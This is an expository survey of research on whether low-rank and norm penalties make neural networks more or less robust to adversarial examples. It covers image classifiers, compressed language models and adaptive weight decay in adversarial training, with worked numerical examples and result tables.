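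Clean accuracy stays the same because the discarded part of w is perpendicular to every input, so it never affected a score. The most damage an attack can do is epsilon times the effective sparsity of w times its L2 norm. Projection can't increase the L2 norm, and the condition ensures that the effective sparsity doesn't rise. The published proof reverses the condition's inequality at one point, but the argument works only with the direction given here.

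The earlier example with one strong coordinate and a hundred weak ones shows what can happen when the condition fails. All the data there lie on a single line. Suppose a classifier uses only the strong coordinate. Projecting its weights onto that line gives the classifier with the smallest L2 norm. The projection removes every direction that the data don't use, but it also raises the effective sparsity from 1 to about 9.4 and makes the classifier much easier to fool.

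Langenberg and colleagues consider the condition easy to meet. Their example is data that use only some of the coordinates, such as images whose border pixels are always black. Projection then deletes the weights on the unused pixels, which cannot increase the L1 norm. For L2 attacks, the theorem would need no condition, because projection never increases the L2 norm.

The theorem assumes a known subspace, whereas a network trained with a nuclear-norm penalty has to learn it. Real images also don't lie exactly in a low-dimensional subspace. A linear network that starts by applying Q has a low-rank first weight matrix, which led Langenberg and colleagues to look closely at the first layers.

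### Tests on two small networks

Langenberg and colleagues tested two networks. The first, for MNIST, was fully connected, with five hidden layers of 20 units each. The second, for Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale images of clothing), had two convolutional layers with 32 filters each, followed by two fully connected layers.

They attacked both with FGSM, 20-step PGD and a third, five-step gradient-based method, all with a budget of 0.05. For each attack, they measured the fooling ratio, the share of correctly classified test images whose predicted class changed. This ratio was slightly below 100% after ordinary training. They plotted the other fooling ratios over the course of training and described the differences without giving numbers.

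They first examined how adversarial training changes the weights by training the ordinary networks further on FGSM or PGD examples. The fooling ratios fell substantially. In the MNIST network, the effective rank and effective sparsity of some matrices also fell, most visibly in the first layer, a 20 × 784 matrix. Its weights looked like noise after ordinary training but showed clear, correlated patterns after adversarial training. The effect was weaker in the convolutional network. The effective sparsity of both convolutional layers dropped substantially, but the effective rank of the second fell only slightly, and more under PGD than FGSM training.

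They then tried to get the same robustness without adversarial training by penalising the weights directly. In the MNIST network, an L1 penalty on the first layer substantially lowered the fooling ratios, both alone and together with a nuclear-norm penalty. The L1 penalty alone also lowered the effective rank, so this experiment can't separate the benefit of low rank from that of sparsity. Adding a penalty on the L1 norm of the product of all the layers' matrices, which requires no decomposition, improved robustness further.

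The convolutional network gives better evidence about the nuclear norm, because every penalised version had the same L1 penalty of 0.01 on both convolutional layers and only the strength of the nuclear-norm penalty on the second layer varied. Langenberg and colleagues report that raising the nuclear-norm penalty made the network significantly more robust. It also lowered clean accuracy.

| Training of the Fashion-MNIST network | Clean accuracy |
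|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.4% |
| On FGSM examples | 86.4% |
| On PGD examples | 86.4% |
| L1 penalty only | 89.2% |
| L1 penalty and nuclear-norm penalty of 0.05 | 86.2% |
| L1 penalty and nuclear-norm penalty of 0.1 | 86.1% |
| L1 penalty and nuclear-norm penalty of 0.5 | 84.0% |

None of the penalties made the networks as robust as adversarial training did. At the strongest setting, the penalised network was less accurate and less robust than the one trained on PGD examples. Langenberg and colleagues conclude that low rank and sparsity matter but don't fully explain why adversarial training works.

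On MNIST, a network trained with only a nuclear-norm penalty reached 96.8% clean accuracy, compared with 95.1% for ordinary training and 96.9% for PGD training. Adding an L1 penalty and tripling the nuclear-norm penalty reduced clean accuracy to 93.3%. The 95.1% figure is low for MNIST, and the PGD-trained network received extra training, so the gains over ordinary training may partly reflect an undertrained baseline.

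### How far to trust the gain

The penalties made these attacks fail more often, but the experiments do not show that low rank was the reason. A nuclear-norm penalty shrinks the weights as well as lowering the rank of the weight matrix, and Langenberg and colleagues did not include an L2 penalty that shrank the weights by the same amount. Smaller weights could therefore account for some or all of the gain.

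González-Martínez and Liu study a penalty that acts on rank without rewarding small weights. The penalty is the square of the effective rank, which they define as the nuclear norm divided by the L2 norm. They prove that a small gradient-descent step on this penalty shrinks singular values below a threshold and enlarges those above it, where the threshold is the squared L2 norm divided by the nuclear norm. For singular values of 5, 1 and 0.2, the threshold is 4.2, so the step enlarges the 5. An L2 attacker could then move this layer's output further than before, even though its effective rank had fallen. González-Martínez and Liu designed the penalty to compress networks and did not test it against attacks.

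The fooling ratio can also make a less accurate model look more robust, because it leaves out images the model already gets wrong. Suppose a network classifies 90 of 100 images correctly and an attack fools it on 45 of them, a ratio of 50%. If a penalty makes the network misclassify six of those 45 without any attack, the ratio falls to 39 out of 84, or 46%, although no image has become harder to attack. Since the ordinary networks had ratios near 100%, this effect can't explain a large improvement, but it could inflate a small one.

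The attacks were weak by today's standards. All three follow the model's gradient, so they could fail to find adversarial examples when the gradient is uninformative, the problem AutoAttack was designed to reduce. The networks were also tiny, and a layer with 20 units has a rank of at most 20 even without a penalty.

### A test on larger networks

Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested both of Langenberg and colleagues' claims in *Truth or Backpropaganda?* (2019). They found that neither held for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes). They used the same definition of effective rank and changed the rank during the last 15 epochs of training. To lower it, they repeatedly set small singular values to zero, and to raise it, they repeatedly capped the large ones. They then attacked the networks with 20 steps of PGD under L-infinity budgets.

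| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 1/255 | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.7% | 32.0% | 0% |
| Ordinary training, lower rank | 94.4% | 31.5% | 0% |
| Ordinary training, higher rank | 93.7% | 22.0% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 79.4% | 74.3% | 35.4% |
| Adversarial training, lower rank | 78.3% | 73.2% | 33.7% |
| Adversarial training, higher rank | 80.0% | 74.9% | 35.6% |

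Lowering the rank never made a network more robust than the unmodified one, and after adversarial training it reduced robust accuracy by one to two points. The results for ordinary networks are less clearly against low rank, because the low-rank version scored nearly ten points higher than the high-rank one at a perturbation size of 1/255. Both still failed completely at 8/255.

This tests the explanation more than it repeats the original experiment. Goldblum and colleagues truncated singular values instead of penalising the nuclear norm, and they used no L1 penalty. They also truncated the singular values of the whole convolution, whereas Langenberg and colleagues penalised those of the filter weights reshaped into a matrix. The two sets of singular values differ when the filter's patches overlap. If the original gain came from smaller or sparser weights, truncation would not reproduce it.

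The timing may also matter. Andriianov and colleagues found that lowering the rank of a language model late, during a short round of fine-tuning, raised validation loss far more than applying the penalty throughout training. A network trained with the penalty from the start can learn features that need fewer directions, but one that loses directions in the last few epochs has little time to adapt. However, truncation lowered the clean accuracy of Goldblum and colleagues' ordinary network by only 0.2 points, so that network seems to have adapted.

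In later work on compressed networks, *Robust low-rank training via approximate orthonormal constraints* (2023) also reports that reducing the rank of a network's layers can make the network less robust. To counter this, both that paper and *Dynamical Low-Rank Compression of Neural Networks with Robustness under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) limit the ratio between each layer's largest and smallest nonzero singular values.

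## When does lower rank make a network easier to fool?

Lowering a layer's rank can make it stretch inputs further in the few directions it keeps. For example, a matrix with singular values 1, 1, 1 and 1 and a matrix with singular values 2, 0, 0 and 0 both have an L2 (Frobenius) norm of 2. The second is simpler as measured by nuclear norm (2 instead of 4), but its spectral norm is twice as large, so an attacker with an L2 budget of 0.5 can move its output by 1 instead of 0.5.

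Whether this helps the attacker depends on what the matrix does to ordinary inputs. Suppose an input of length 1 has a component of 0.5 along each of the four directions. Both matrices turn it into an output of length 1 (for the second, 2 × 0.5 = 1), but the attack changes the second output twice as much. If the input lies entirely along the first direction, the second matrix doubles both the signal and the attack, so the attacker gains nothing. Low rank does the most harm when a layer relies on directions that contain only a small part of its ordinary inputs.

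### Scale and concentration

A nuclear-norm penalty makes a matrix smaller overall, and it also concentrates what remains in fewer directions. The spectral norm is the product of two factors that measure these effects:

spectral norm = L2 norm × (spectral norm / L2 norm)

The first factor is the scale, and the second is the concentration. The concentration is 1 for a rank-one matrix and 1/√rank when all the nonzero singular values are equal. The table's example is a matrix with singular values 2, 1, 1 and 1.

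| Step | Singular values | L2 norm | Concentration | Spectral norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2, 1, 1, 1 | 2.65 | 0.76 | 2 |
| Subtract 0.5 | 1.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.73 | 0.87 | 1.5 |
| Subtract 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Subtract 1, then restore the L2 norm | 2.65, 0, 0, 0 | 2.65 | 1 | 2.65 |

Subtraction alone always lowers the spectral norm, because it shrinks the largest singular value along with the others. But if the penalty makes the network's scores too small to fit the data, training can enlarge the remaining singular values. In the last row, the matrix has regained its original scale, and its spectral norm is 32% larger than at the start. The penalty's net effect depends on how much of the lost scale training restores.

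A nuclear-norm penalty shrinks a network's weights and lowers the rank of its weight matrices. Batch normalisation undoes the shrinking but doesn't restore the rank, so in a normalised network the penalty might lose the robustness that comes from smaller weights while the lower rank still makes the network easier to fool.

### A bound that separates the two

Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, make the same separation in a theorem. They call a matrix spectrally compressible if its k largest singular values account for nearly all of its nuclear norm. Let t be the share of the nuclear norm outside these k values, and let b be the fraction by which the k-th value falls short of the largest. For an h × h matrix,

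spectral norm ≤ (1 − t)/(1 − b) × √h/k × L2 norm

The k largest singular values add up to (1 − t) times the nuclear norm, and each is at least (1 − b) times the spectral norm, so k × (1 − b) × spectral norm is at most (1 − t) × nuclear norm. The nuclear norm is at most √h times the L2 norm, so the spectral norm is at most (1 − t)√h / (k(1 − b)) times the L2 norm. This factor depends on the matrix's structure but not its scale.

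If the singular values are 1, 1, 1 and 1, then k = 4 and the bound gives the true value, 1. If they are 2, 0, 0 and 0, then k = 1 and the bound gives 4, twice the true value, because the second step allows for four nonzero singular values when there is only one.

An upper limit can rise without the spectral norm rising, so the argument also needs a lower limit. Barsbey and colleagues prove that

spectral norm ≥ √((1 − h × t²)/k) × L2 norm

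For a matrix of rank k, t is zero and the spectral norm is at least the L2 norm divided by √k. This bound is exact for both matrices above. For a matrix that is only approximately low-rank, the guarantee soon disappears. With h = 400, the bound is uninformative once the smaller singular values make up 5% of the nuclear norm.

To cover a whole network, Barsbey and colleagues multiply the layers' upper limits together, then correct for how well the dominant directions of consecutive layers line up. For a two-class network, the rise in average loss under an L2 attack is at most the attack budget times this product times the L2 norm of the final layer's weights. They tested the bound on networks with two hidden layers of 300 units, trained at various ranks to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. The bound was about ten times the measured rise in loss, but the correlation between the two was 0.947.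 As the rank fell, the spectral norms rose, while the alignment between layers showed no consistent pattern.

### A nuclear-norm penalty at fixed scale

Barsbey and colleagues then tested a nuclear-norm penalty on a network with one hidden layer of 400 ReLU units, trained on MNIST. They applied the penalty to the first layer and rescaled that layer to a fixed L2 norm after every training step, so the penalty could change only the relative sizes of its singular values.

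As the penalty increased, more singular values could be removed without reducing clean accuracy, but the network's robust accuracy fell sharply. The fall is shown only in a graph, without exact figures. The attack was AutoPGD, the self-adjusting form of PGD included in AutoAttack. For networks without adversarial training, the L2 budget was usually 0.125, a quarter of the standard one, because larger budgets leave too little robust accuracy to compare.

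As the penalty grew, the attacker's changes lined up more closely with the dominant directions, and their effect on the hidden layer grew relative to the signal from the image. In a similar network trained on CIFAR-10, attacks on 100 images used all 20 of the strongest directions when there was no penalty, but concentrated on a few when the penalty was 0.05. On one image, PGD had settled on the strongest direction by its sixth step. An attack that uses only the network's scores, not its weights, reached the same kind of direction after about 200 steps.

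This is good evidence that concentration does harm when the scale stays the same. It is weaker evidence about an ordinary nuclear-norm penalty, because the rescaling removes the shrinkage that should make a network harder to fool. The experiment didn't test the penalty without the rescaling, so it can't show which effect would be larger. It also doesn't contradict Langenberg and colleagues, whose penalised networks had weights that were free to shrink.

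The distinction also explains part of what Goldblum and colleagues found. Deleting small singular values barely affected the robustness of their ordinary network, as expected, since it leaves the largest one unchanged. Concentration doesn't explain why capping the large singular values made the network easier to fool, though batch normalisation may have undone the caps.

In another experiment, Barsbey and colleagues found that scale and concentration harm robustness in different ways. In fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10, raising the fixed L2 norm made the networks easier to fool with ordinary attacks but not with universal ones, in which a single change fools a network on many inputs. Concentrating the weights in a few units without changing the L2 norm made the networks easier to fool with both. This fits the theory, since a larger scale strengthens every direction equally, whereas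 concentration creates a few strong directions that an attacker can use on any image. A ResNet-18 gave similar results.

### When the scale is free to change

For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Barsbey and colleagues replaced the fixed L2 norm with ordinary weight decay. They lowered the rank by writing each layer as a product of two narrow matrices, because a nuclear-norm penalty would have taken too much computation. Robust accuracy still fell as the rank fell, whether the attack was FGSM, the full AutoAttack or Square Attack. Square Attack doesn't use gradients, so misleading gradients are unlikely to explain the drop.

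This is closer to normal practice, but it tests a limit on rank rather than a penalty that shrinks the weights. The nearest test of such a penalty uses group lasso, which adds up the L2 lengths of a matrix's rows, each containing the weights into one unit. Group lasso shrinks all the rows and removes the weakest first, much as the nuclear norm does with singular values. On ResNet-18, a very weak group lasso slightly raised robust accuracy, and stronger ones lowered it. Barsbey and colleagues explain that the harm from concentration eventually outweighs the benefit of smaller weights.

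To isolate the harm, most of their tests on rows use a modified penalty, the sum of the row lengths divided by the L2 norm of the list of row lengths. Like effective rank, this ratio doesn't depend on scale.

The paper reports robust accuracies for two transformers, ViT and Swin, that were pretrained on a large image collection and then fine-tuned with group lasso. It doesn't state whether the group lasso was the ordinary or the modified version. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy, in per cent. In tests on rows, attacks were usually limited to an L-infinity change of 2/255.

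| Penalty strength | ViT on CIFAR-10 | Swin on SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.0 / 38.3 | 88.9 / 38.4 |
| 0.001 | 92.6 / 36.2 | 87.7 / 36.0 |
| 0.005 | 92.1 / 36.9 | 88.7 / 35.7 |
| 0.01 | 89.3 / 21.9 | 88.0 / 32.6 |
| 0.05 | 87.3 / 12.3 | 88.1 / 15.5 |
| 0.1 | 82.9 / 11.1 | 87.5 / 8.3 |

The strongest penalty lowered Swin's clean accuracy by only 1.4 points but its robust accuracy by 30.1 points, so checking clean accuracy alone would have missed nearly all of the damage. Neither transformer showed the small initial gain that ResNet-18 did.

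These penalties concentrate weight in a few rows, which is not the same as lowering the rank, but the theory is similar. A few heavy rows raise the largest sum of absolute weights into any one unit, which determines a layer's sensitivity to L-infinity attacks, just as a few large singular values raise its sensitivity to L2 attacks. Adding an L1 penalty on individual weights offset the harm from concentrated rows under L-infinity attacks but had no effect on the harm from concentrated singular values under L2 attacks. Langenberg and colleagues combined an L1 penalty with a nuclear-norm penalty and tested only L-infinity attacks, which may be a more favourable setting for low rank.

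### Adversarial training and transfer learning

Barsbey and colleagues found that adversarial training made networks more robust overall, but robust accuracy still fell as the weights became concentrated in fewer rows or fewer singular values. They trained the networks on CIFAR-10, with PGD examples making up half of each batch, and attacked them at the standard budgets of 8/255 for L-infinity and 0.5 for L2.

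At full size, adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks with the modified row penalty never matched the clean or robust accuracy of unpenalised ones. But as more whole filters were removed, the unpenalised networks deteriorated faster, and the penalised ones did considerably better. Someone who has to deploy a small network may therefore want the penalty, even though it would make a full-sized network less accurate.

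The transfer test used ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-100 with penalties of various strengths. Everything except the last layer was then frozen, and a new last layer was trained for CIFAR-10. Networks trained with stronger penalties on CIFAR-100 were easier to fool on CIFAR-10. Fine-tuning alone could also introduce the weakness. When CLIP, a model that matches images with text, was fine-tuned on captioned photographs with a penalty on its rows, its robust accuracy fell on ImageNet, a large image collection that the fine-tuning hadn't used.

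### The condition number

Other researchers describe the problem using the condition number of a matrix, which is its largest singular value divided by its smallest nonzero one. It concerns the percentage change in the output for a given percentage change in the input. Suppose a matrix has singular values 2 and 1. An input of length 1 along the weaker direction gives an output of length 1, and a change of 0.1 along the stronger direction moves the output by 0.2. A 10% change in the input has become a 20% change in the output, which matches the condition number of 2.

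*Robust low-rank training via approximate orthonormal constraints* bounds a network's relative sensitivity by the product of its layers' condition numbers, times constants that depend on the activation functions. The bound resembles the product of spectral norms, but halving a layer's weights leaves its condition number unchanged, so a network can't look more robust merely because its scores have shrunk.

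The condition number can understate how sensitive a low-rank layer is to small input changes, because it leaves out the singular values that are zero. The matrices with singular values (1, 1, 1, 1) and (2, 0, 0, 0) both have a condition number of 1. For the second matrix, an input of length 1 spread evenly over the four directions gives an output of length 1. Changing that input by 0.1 along the first direction changes the output by 0.2, or 20%, although a condition number of 1 should limit the change to 10%. The bound fails because it assumes that the input lies entirely in the directions that the layer keeps.

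A low condition number is still useful in a low-rank layer. Among matrices with a given rank and L2 norm, the spectral norm is smallest when all the nonzero singular values are equal, so bringing these values closer together at a fixed rank and scale makes the layer less sensitive in its most sensitive direction.

### Keeping the singular values close together

*Robust low-rank training* compared ways of training LeNet5, a small convolutional network, on MNIST. The condition numbers of the network's layers grew moderately with full-rank training, but by orders of magnitude with three existing low-rank methods, all set to remove 80% of the parameters. The paper's explanation is that the few remaining singular values have to become very large to match the accuracy of the full network.

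Its remedy, called CondLR, stores each weight matrix as a product USVᵀ. U and V have perpendicular columns of length 1, and S is a small square matrix that contains all the singular values. At each training step, the method does the following:

1. Update U and V, then restore their columns to being perpendicular and of length 1.
2. Update S.
3. Compute s, the square root of the average squared singular value of S.
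4. Move any singular value outside a narrow band around s to the nearest edge of the band.

The width of the band sets the largest condition number allowed. For example, with singular values 5, 1 and 0.2, s is 2.95. With a maximum condition number of 1.5, the band runs from 2.36 to 3.54, and the singular values become 3.54, 2.36 and 2.36. The L2 norm falls only from 5.1 to 4.9, but the spectral norm falls from 5 to 3.54, so the method reduces concentration with little change in scale. According to the paper, networks trained with this method keep or improve both the clean and the robust accuracy of the full-rank network. Its theory shows that the method comes close to a well-conditioned low-rank network that performs well, if one exists.

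*Dynamical Low-Rank Compression of Neural Networks with Robustness under Adversarial Attacks* criticises CondLR for needing the rank in advance, since a poor choice combined with a hard band can lower accuracy. Its own method, RobustDLRT, adjusts the rank during training and replaces the band with a penalty, equal to √r times the standard deviation of the r squared singular values. The penalty is zero when they are all equal. It also limits the condition number:

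condition number ≤ exp(penalty / (√2 × smallest singular value²))

For singular values 3 and 4, the penalty is 4.95 and the bound on the condition number is 1.48, close to the true value of 1.33. For singular values 5 and 1, the bound is about 160,000, while the true value is 5. The bound is useful only if the smallest singular value is not too small, which is one reason the method discards small singular values during training.

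In one layer of VGG16, a convolutional network, low-rank training without a penalty gave singular values from 0.82 to 2.78, compared with 0.94 to 1.86 in the full-rank layer. The condition number, the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest, was 3.4 instead of 2.0. Under a single-step L2 attack with a budget of 0.3, the low-rank network's accuracy was 43.4% and the full-rank network's was 55.0%. The paper attributes this gap to the condition number, but the low-rank layer's spectral norm was also about 50% larger, so the relative spread of the singular values or their scale could explain the gap equally well.

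The next table compares training methods for VGG16 on UCM, a set of aerial photographs. "LoRA" here means training the low-rank factors by ordinary gradient descent, without keeping the columns of U and V perpendicular. The attack is again single-step L2, with a budget of 0.1.

| Training method | Compression | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobustDLRT, no penalty | 95.3% | 93.9% | 72.4% |
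| RobustDLRT, penalty strength 0.075 | 95.8% | 94.6% | 78.7% |
| LoRA, penalty strength 0.075 | 95.8% | 88.6% | 73.8% |

The penalty raised accuracy under attack by 6.3 points at almost the same compression, without lowering clean accuracy. It was less useful with LoRA, because S contains all of the layer's singular values only when U and V have perpendicular columns of length 1. Across its experiments, the paper reports compression above 94% with networks at least as robust as full-rank ones.

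A single-step attack is a weak test, however, and a stronger attack might narrow the gap. Halving every singular value also cuts the penalty to a quarter, so some of the improvement could come from smaller weights rather than better conditioning. The nuclear-norm results have the same ambiguity.

Barsbey and colleagues tried remedies based on their bound. They penalised differences among the strongest 5% of a layer's filters, and chose how many filters to remove from each layer by how much weight they contain. These changes improved both clean and robust accuracy after pruning. In a separate test, penalising the alignment between consecutive layers' dominant directions also improved robustness.

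### Low-rank language models

Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025), in *Decomposed Trust*, reach a more favourable conclusion about low rank. They compressed trained language models by replacing each large weight matrix with a low-rank approximation, and found that attacks usually reduced the compressed models' accuracy by less than the original models'.

The researchers compressed LLaMA-2 13B with three methods. Plain singular value decomposition (SVD) keeps the largest singular values, FWSVD first weights the parameters by importance, and BASEL selects directions by their contribution to the model's task. The compression setting is the share of the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values, that the model keeps. The researchers also applied SVD to Qwen-2.5 7B.

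The tests covered three tasks: judging whether a film review is positive (SST-2), whether two questions mean the same thing (QQP), and whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI). The altered texts came from AdvGLUE++, a collection made with several attack methods that largely preserved the meaning of the originals. The table gives the drop in accuracy from the original texts to the altered ones, in percentage points.

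| Model | SST-2 | QQP | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B, uncompressed | 0.1 | 9.9 | 4.7 |
| LLaMA-2 13B, uncompressed | 18.8 | 37.5 | 6.8 |
| LLaMA-2 13B, SVD keeping 70% | 17.3 | 16.4 | 2.3 |
| LLaMA-2 13B, SVD keeping 50% | 19.6 | 9.9 | −3.2 |
| LLaMA-2 13B, SVD keeping 30% | −3.5 | 1.6 | 13.4 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B, uncompressed | 21.9 | 63.4 | 23.7 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B, SVD keeping 70% | 2.3 | 1.2 | 16.2 |
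| Qwen-2.5 7B, SVD keeping 50% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 2.3 |

Asante and colleagues tested nine compressed versions of LLaMA-2 13B across all three methods. The fall was smaller than in the uncompressed model for all nine versions on QQP, seven on SST-2 and only three on MNLI. For Qwen, the fall was smaller on every task.

A model can lose little accuracy under attack and still have low robust accuracy. For example, a model that ignores the text and guesses gets about half the answers right on a two-way task, with or without an attack. The problem is milder in the aerial-photograph results, where LoRA's accuracy fell the least of the three methods, by 14.8 points, mainly because its clean accuracy was lower.

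Asante and colleagues report only how far scores fell on these three tasks, and several of the figures look like those of a model close to guessing. Qwen with half its nuclear norm lost 0.02 points on two tasks, and some compressed LLaMA models did better on the attacked texts than on the originals. Compression clearly damaged the models in other ways. On a test of moral judgement without worked examples, LLaMA-2 13B's score fell from 52.9% to 12.8% after SVD at the 50% setting. The uncompressed 7B model's scores also fell much less under attack than the 13B model's, so a small fall doesn't require low rank.

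The attacks also differ from those in the image experiments. AdvGLUE++ is a fixed set of altered texts, so nobody searched for changes that would fool the compressed models in particular. Barsbey and colleagues' explanation depends on such a search, because the attacker must find the few directions in which a low-rank network is most sensitive. A compressed model could resist changes that fool other models and still be easy to fool with changes designed for it.

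Asante and colleagues attribute the improvement to a lower condition number, since the smallest singular value is larger after the deletion. For example, deleting 0.2 from singular values of 5, 1 and 0.2 lowers the condition number from 25 to 5. But the spectral norm is still 5, so a change along the strongest direction moves the layer's output as far as before. The condition number can fall here but rise in low-rank training because deletion leaves the remaining singular values unchanged, whereas training at low rank can enlarge them to make up for the missing directions.

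The language-model results don't contradict the image results, because those experiments lowered the rank in a different way, used attacks that were not aimed at the compressed model, and relied on a measure that can favour weaker models.

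## Do norm penalties help when a model is trained on attacks?

Most researchers who want a robust image classifier already use adversarial training, so for them the practical question is whether a norm penalty adds anything. Adversarial training looks for a minimum over weights of a maximum over input changes:

minimise over w: average over training inputs x of [maximum over δ within the budget of loss(x + δ, w)]

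An attack such as PGD approximates the change δ that most increases the loss for each input, and a gradient step then adjusts the weights w. An L2 penalty on w goes outside the maximum over δ because the attacker can't change the weights.

### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that when adversarial training goes on too long, robust accuracy can peak and then fall on test images while it keeps rising on training images. They called this robust overfitting. Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues report in *Towards Efficient and Effective Adversarial Training* that stopping PGD training early was enough to beat TRADES, a more elaborate method that also penalises differences between predictions for clean and attacked images.

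In ordinary training, a large network can often fit every training image without losing test accuracy, so limiting its complexity has little benefit. Adversarial training, however, has a clear overfitting problem that a norm penalty could reduce.

In *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani tested whether ordinary weight decay fixes robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on held-out images falls as training continues. They trained a WideResNet-28-10, a wide 28-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with seven-step PGD attacks at 8/255. With weak decay, robust accuracy on held-out images rose and then fell. Strong decay removed the fall, but the network then fitted the attacked training images badly and was less robust overall. The best strength they tried, 0.00089, still left some robust overfitting.

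### A penalty at the data points

A theorem in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) helps explain why adversarial training might also need a weight penalty. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so near an input x, the change in its scores equals the change in the input multiplied by a matrix J(x), called the Jacobian. J(x) is the product of the weight matrices, with the row for each unit that is off at x set to zero.

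If the attack budget is so small that the attacker can't leave the piece that contains x, then for L2 attacks

largest change in the scores = epsilon × spectral norm of J(x)

Roth and colleagues prove, for several combinations of norms, that training against an attacker who maximises the change in the network's scores is the same as penalising how far the network stretches inputs near each training point. PGD normally maximises the classification loss instead. They also assume that the attack uses unlimited step sizes.

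Under these conditions, PGD becomes the power method, a standard way to find a matrix's largest singular value. Each iteration multiplies the current change by J(x) and then by its transpose, and rescales the result. If the singular values are 2 and 1 and the attack starts with equal components along both directions, one iteration multiplies the components by 4 and 1. This puts 94% of the squared length along the stronger direction, and a second iteration raises it to 99.6%. With singular values of 1.1 and 1, one iteration reaches only 59%. Roth and colleagues use this to explain why training on single-step attacks often fails to protect against iterative ones.

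A weight penalty does not depend on where the data are. In the earlier example of a function that rises steeply between two classes, it would penalize the steep slope even though no attacker can reach it. The local penalty is zero because the function is flat at the data points.

In experiments on CIFAR-10, Roth and colleagues chose penalty strengths that gave the same clean accuracy as adversarial training. A penalty on the Jacobian's spectral norm made networks as robust as adversarial training did, and both methods greatly reduced the Jacobian's singular values at test images. A penalty on the spectral norms of the weight matrices hardly changed those singular values or the robustness. The attack used only ten steps, though Roth and colleagues report the same conclusions with more. The networks also contained batch normalisation, which can undo a limit on the weights, so the comparison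 is somewhat unfair to the weight penalty.

However, training enforces the local penalty only at the training images, while a bound on the weights also constrains the model at test images, if only loosely. It is therefore reasonable to combine adversarial training with a weight penalty, even though the weight penalty gives little robustness on its own.

### Resetting the decay at every step

Ghiasi and colleagues suspected that a fixed decay strength is wrong for much of training, because the loss gradient changes in size while the strength does not. Their adaptive weight decay resets the strength λ at every step:

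λ = c × (L2 norm of the loss gradient) / (L2 norm of the weights)

The constant c is chosen before training and is usually 0.022. If the gradient has length 0.5 and the weights have length 25, λ is 0.00044. The decay term, which pulls the weights towards zero, then has length 0.00044 × 25 = 0.011, or 2.2% of the gradient's length. To keep λ steady, the method averages each new value with earlier ones, with the new value counting for 90% of the average. The extra computation is negligible, since training computes the gradient anyway.

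The ordinary weight decay term gets smaller as the weights shrink, but the adaptive term is always 2.2% as long as the gradient. Adaptive decay therefore acts like a penalty on the L2 norm instead of its square, with a strength proportional to the gradient's length. Ghiasi and colleagues argue that this limits overfitting when gradients are large and avoids shrinking the weights needlessly once the loss is flat.

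They compared the two kinds of decay on six image datasets, training every model with seven-step PGD at 8/255. They tried up to twice as many strengths for ordinary decay as for adaptive decay, so the comparison was fair to the baseline. Each cell gives the value for ordinary decay first, then the value for adaptive decay.

| Dataset | L2 norm of weights | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack accuracy (%) |
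|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 35.6 / 7.1 | 84.3 / 87.1 | 45.2 / 50.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 51.3 / 13.4 | 60.2 / 61.4 | 22.5 / 27.2 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 25.6 / 15.0 | 47.9 / 48.5 | 16.7 / 19.7 |
| SVHN | 102.1 / 5.4 | 92.0 / 93.0 | 44.2 / 47.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 14.4 / 9.1 | 84.0 / 85.4 | 78.7 / 79.2 |
| Flowers | 19.9 / 13.9 | 91.0 / 90.4 | 32.4 / 39.2 |

Robust accuracy rose on every dataset, and clean accuracy rose on all but Flowers. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy rose by 4.6 points, about a fifth of its original value.

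The length of training affects the size of the gain. They retuned ordinary decay for each length and kept c fixed.

| Epochs | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, adaptive | CIFAR-100, ordinary | CIFAR-100, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 48.0% | 49.5% | 25.1% | 26.4% |
| 100 | 46.6% | 51.2% | 23.4% | 26.7% |
| 200 | 45.7% | 50.0% | 22.2% | 26.4% |
| 300 | 44.5% | 48.8% | 22.3% | 26.4% |

With ordinary decay, longer training made the networks less robust, even though each run kept the checkpoint that did best on held-out images. Adaptive decay prevented most of this loss, but training with ordinary decay for only 50 epochs would have achieved much of the same gain. When each method is trained for its best number of epochs, adaptive decay is ahead by 3.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.6 on CIFAR-100.

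The gain also nearly disappears when robust overfitting is mild. On ImageNet, with a form of adversarial training that used less compute and did not overfit, the best robust accuracy was 26.7% with ordinary decay and 26.8% with adaptive decay. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 2/255 instead of 8/255, the gain was half a percentage point. Both results support the view that the penalty works by reducing overfitting.

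The training losses support it more clearly on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. Ghiasi and colleagues report each network's training loss plus an ordinary L2 penalty. On CIFAR-100, subtracting the penalty leaves a loss of about 0.01 for ordinary decay and 1.47 for adaptive decay, so only the ordinary network had almost memorised its training set. On CIFAR-10, the losses are about 0.02 and 0.06, so both networks fitted the data closely, yet the gain in robustness was just as large as on CIFAR-100.

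It's also doubtful that the smaller norm itself made the networks robust. Wide residual networks normally contain batch normalisation, which cancels the scale of the weights before it. Strong ordinary weight decay also produced small norms, but robustness was poor. The adaptive rule changes training throughout, including the effective learning rate of normalised layers, and the final norm may be mostly a by-product.

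### Sensitivity to one number

Pang and colleagues (2021) examined how hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training, affect adversarial training. According to Sriramanan and colleagues, Pang's group improved on TRADES by attending to such details. Decay strength is one of these settings, and the CIFAR-100 experiments show that results can depend heavily on it.

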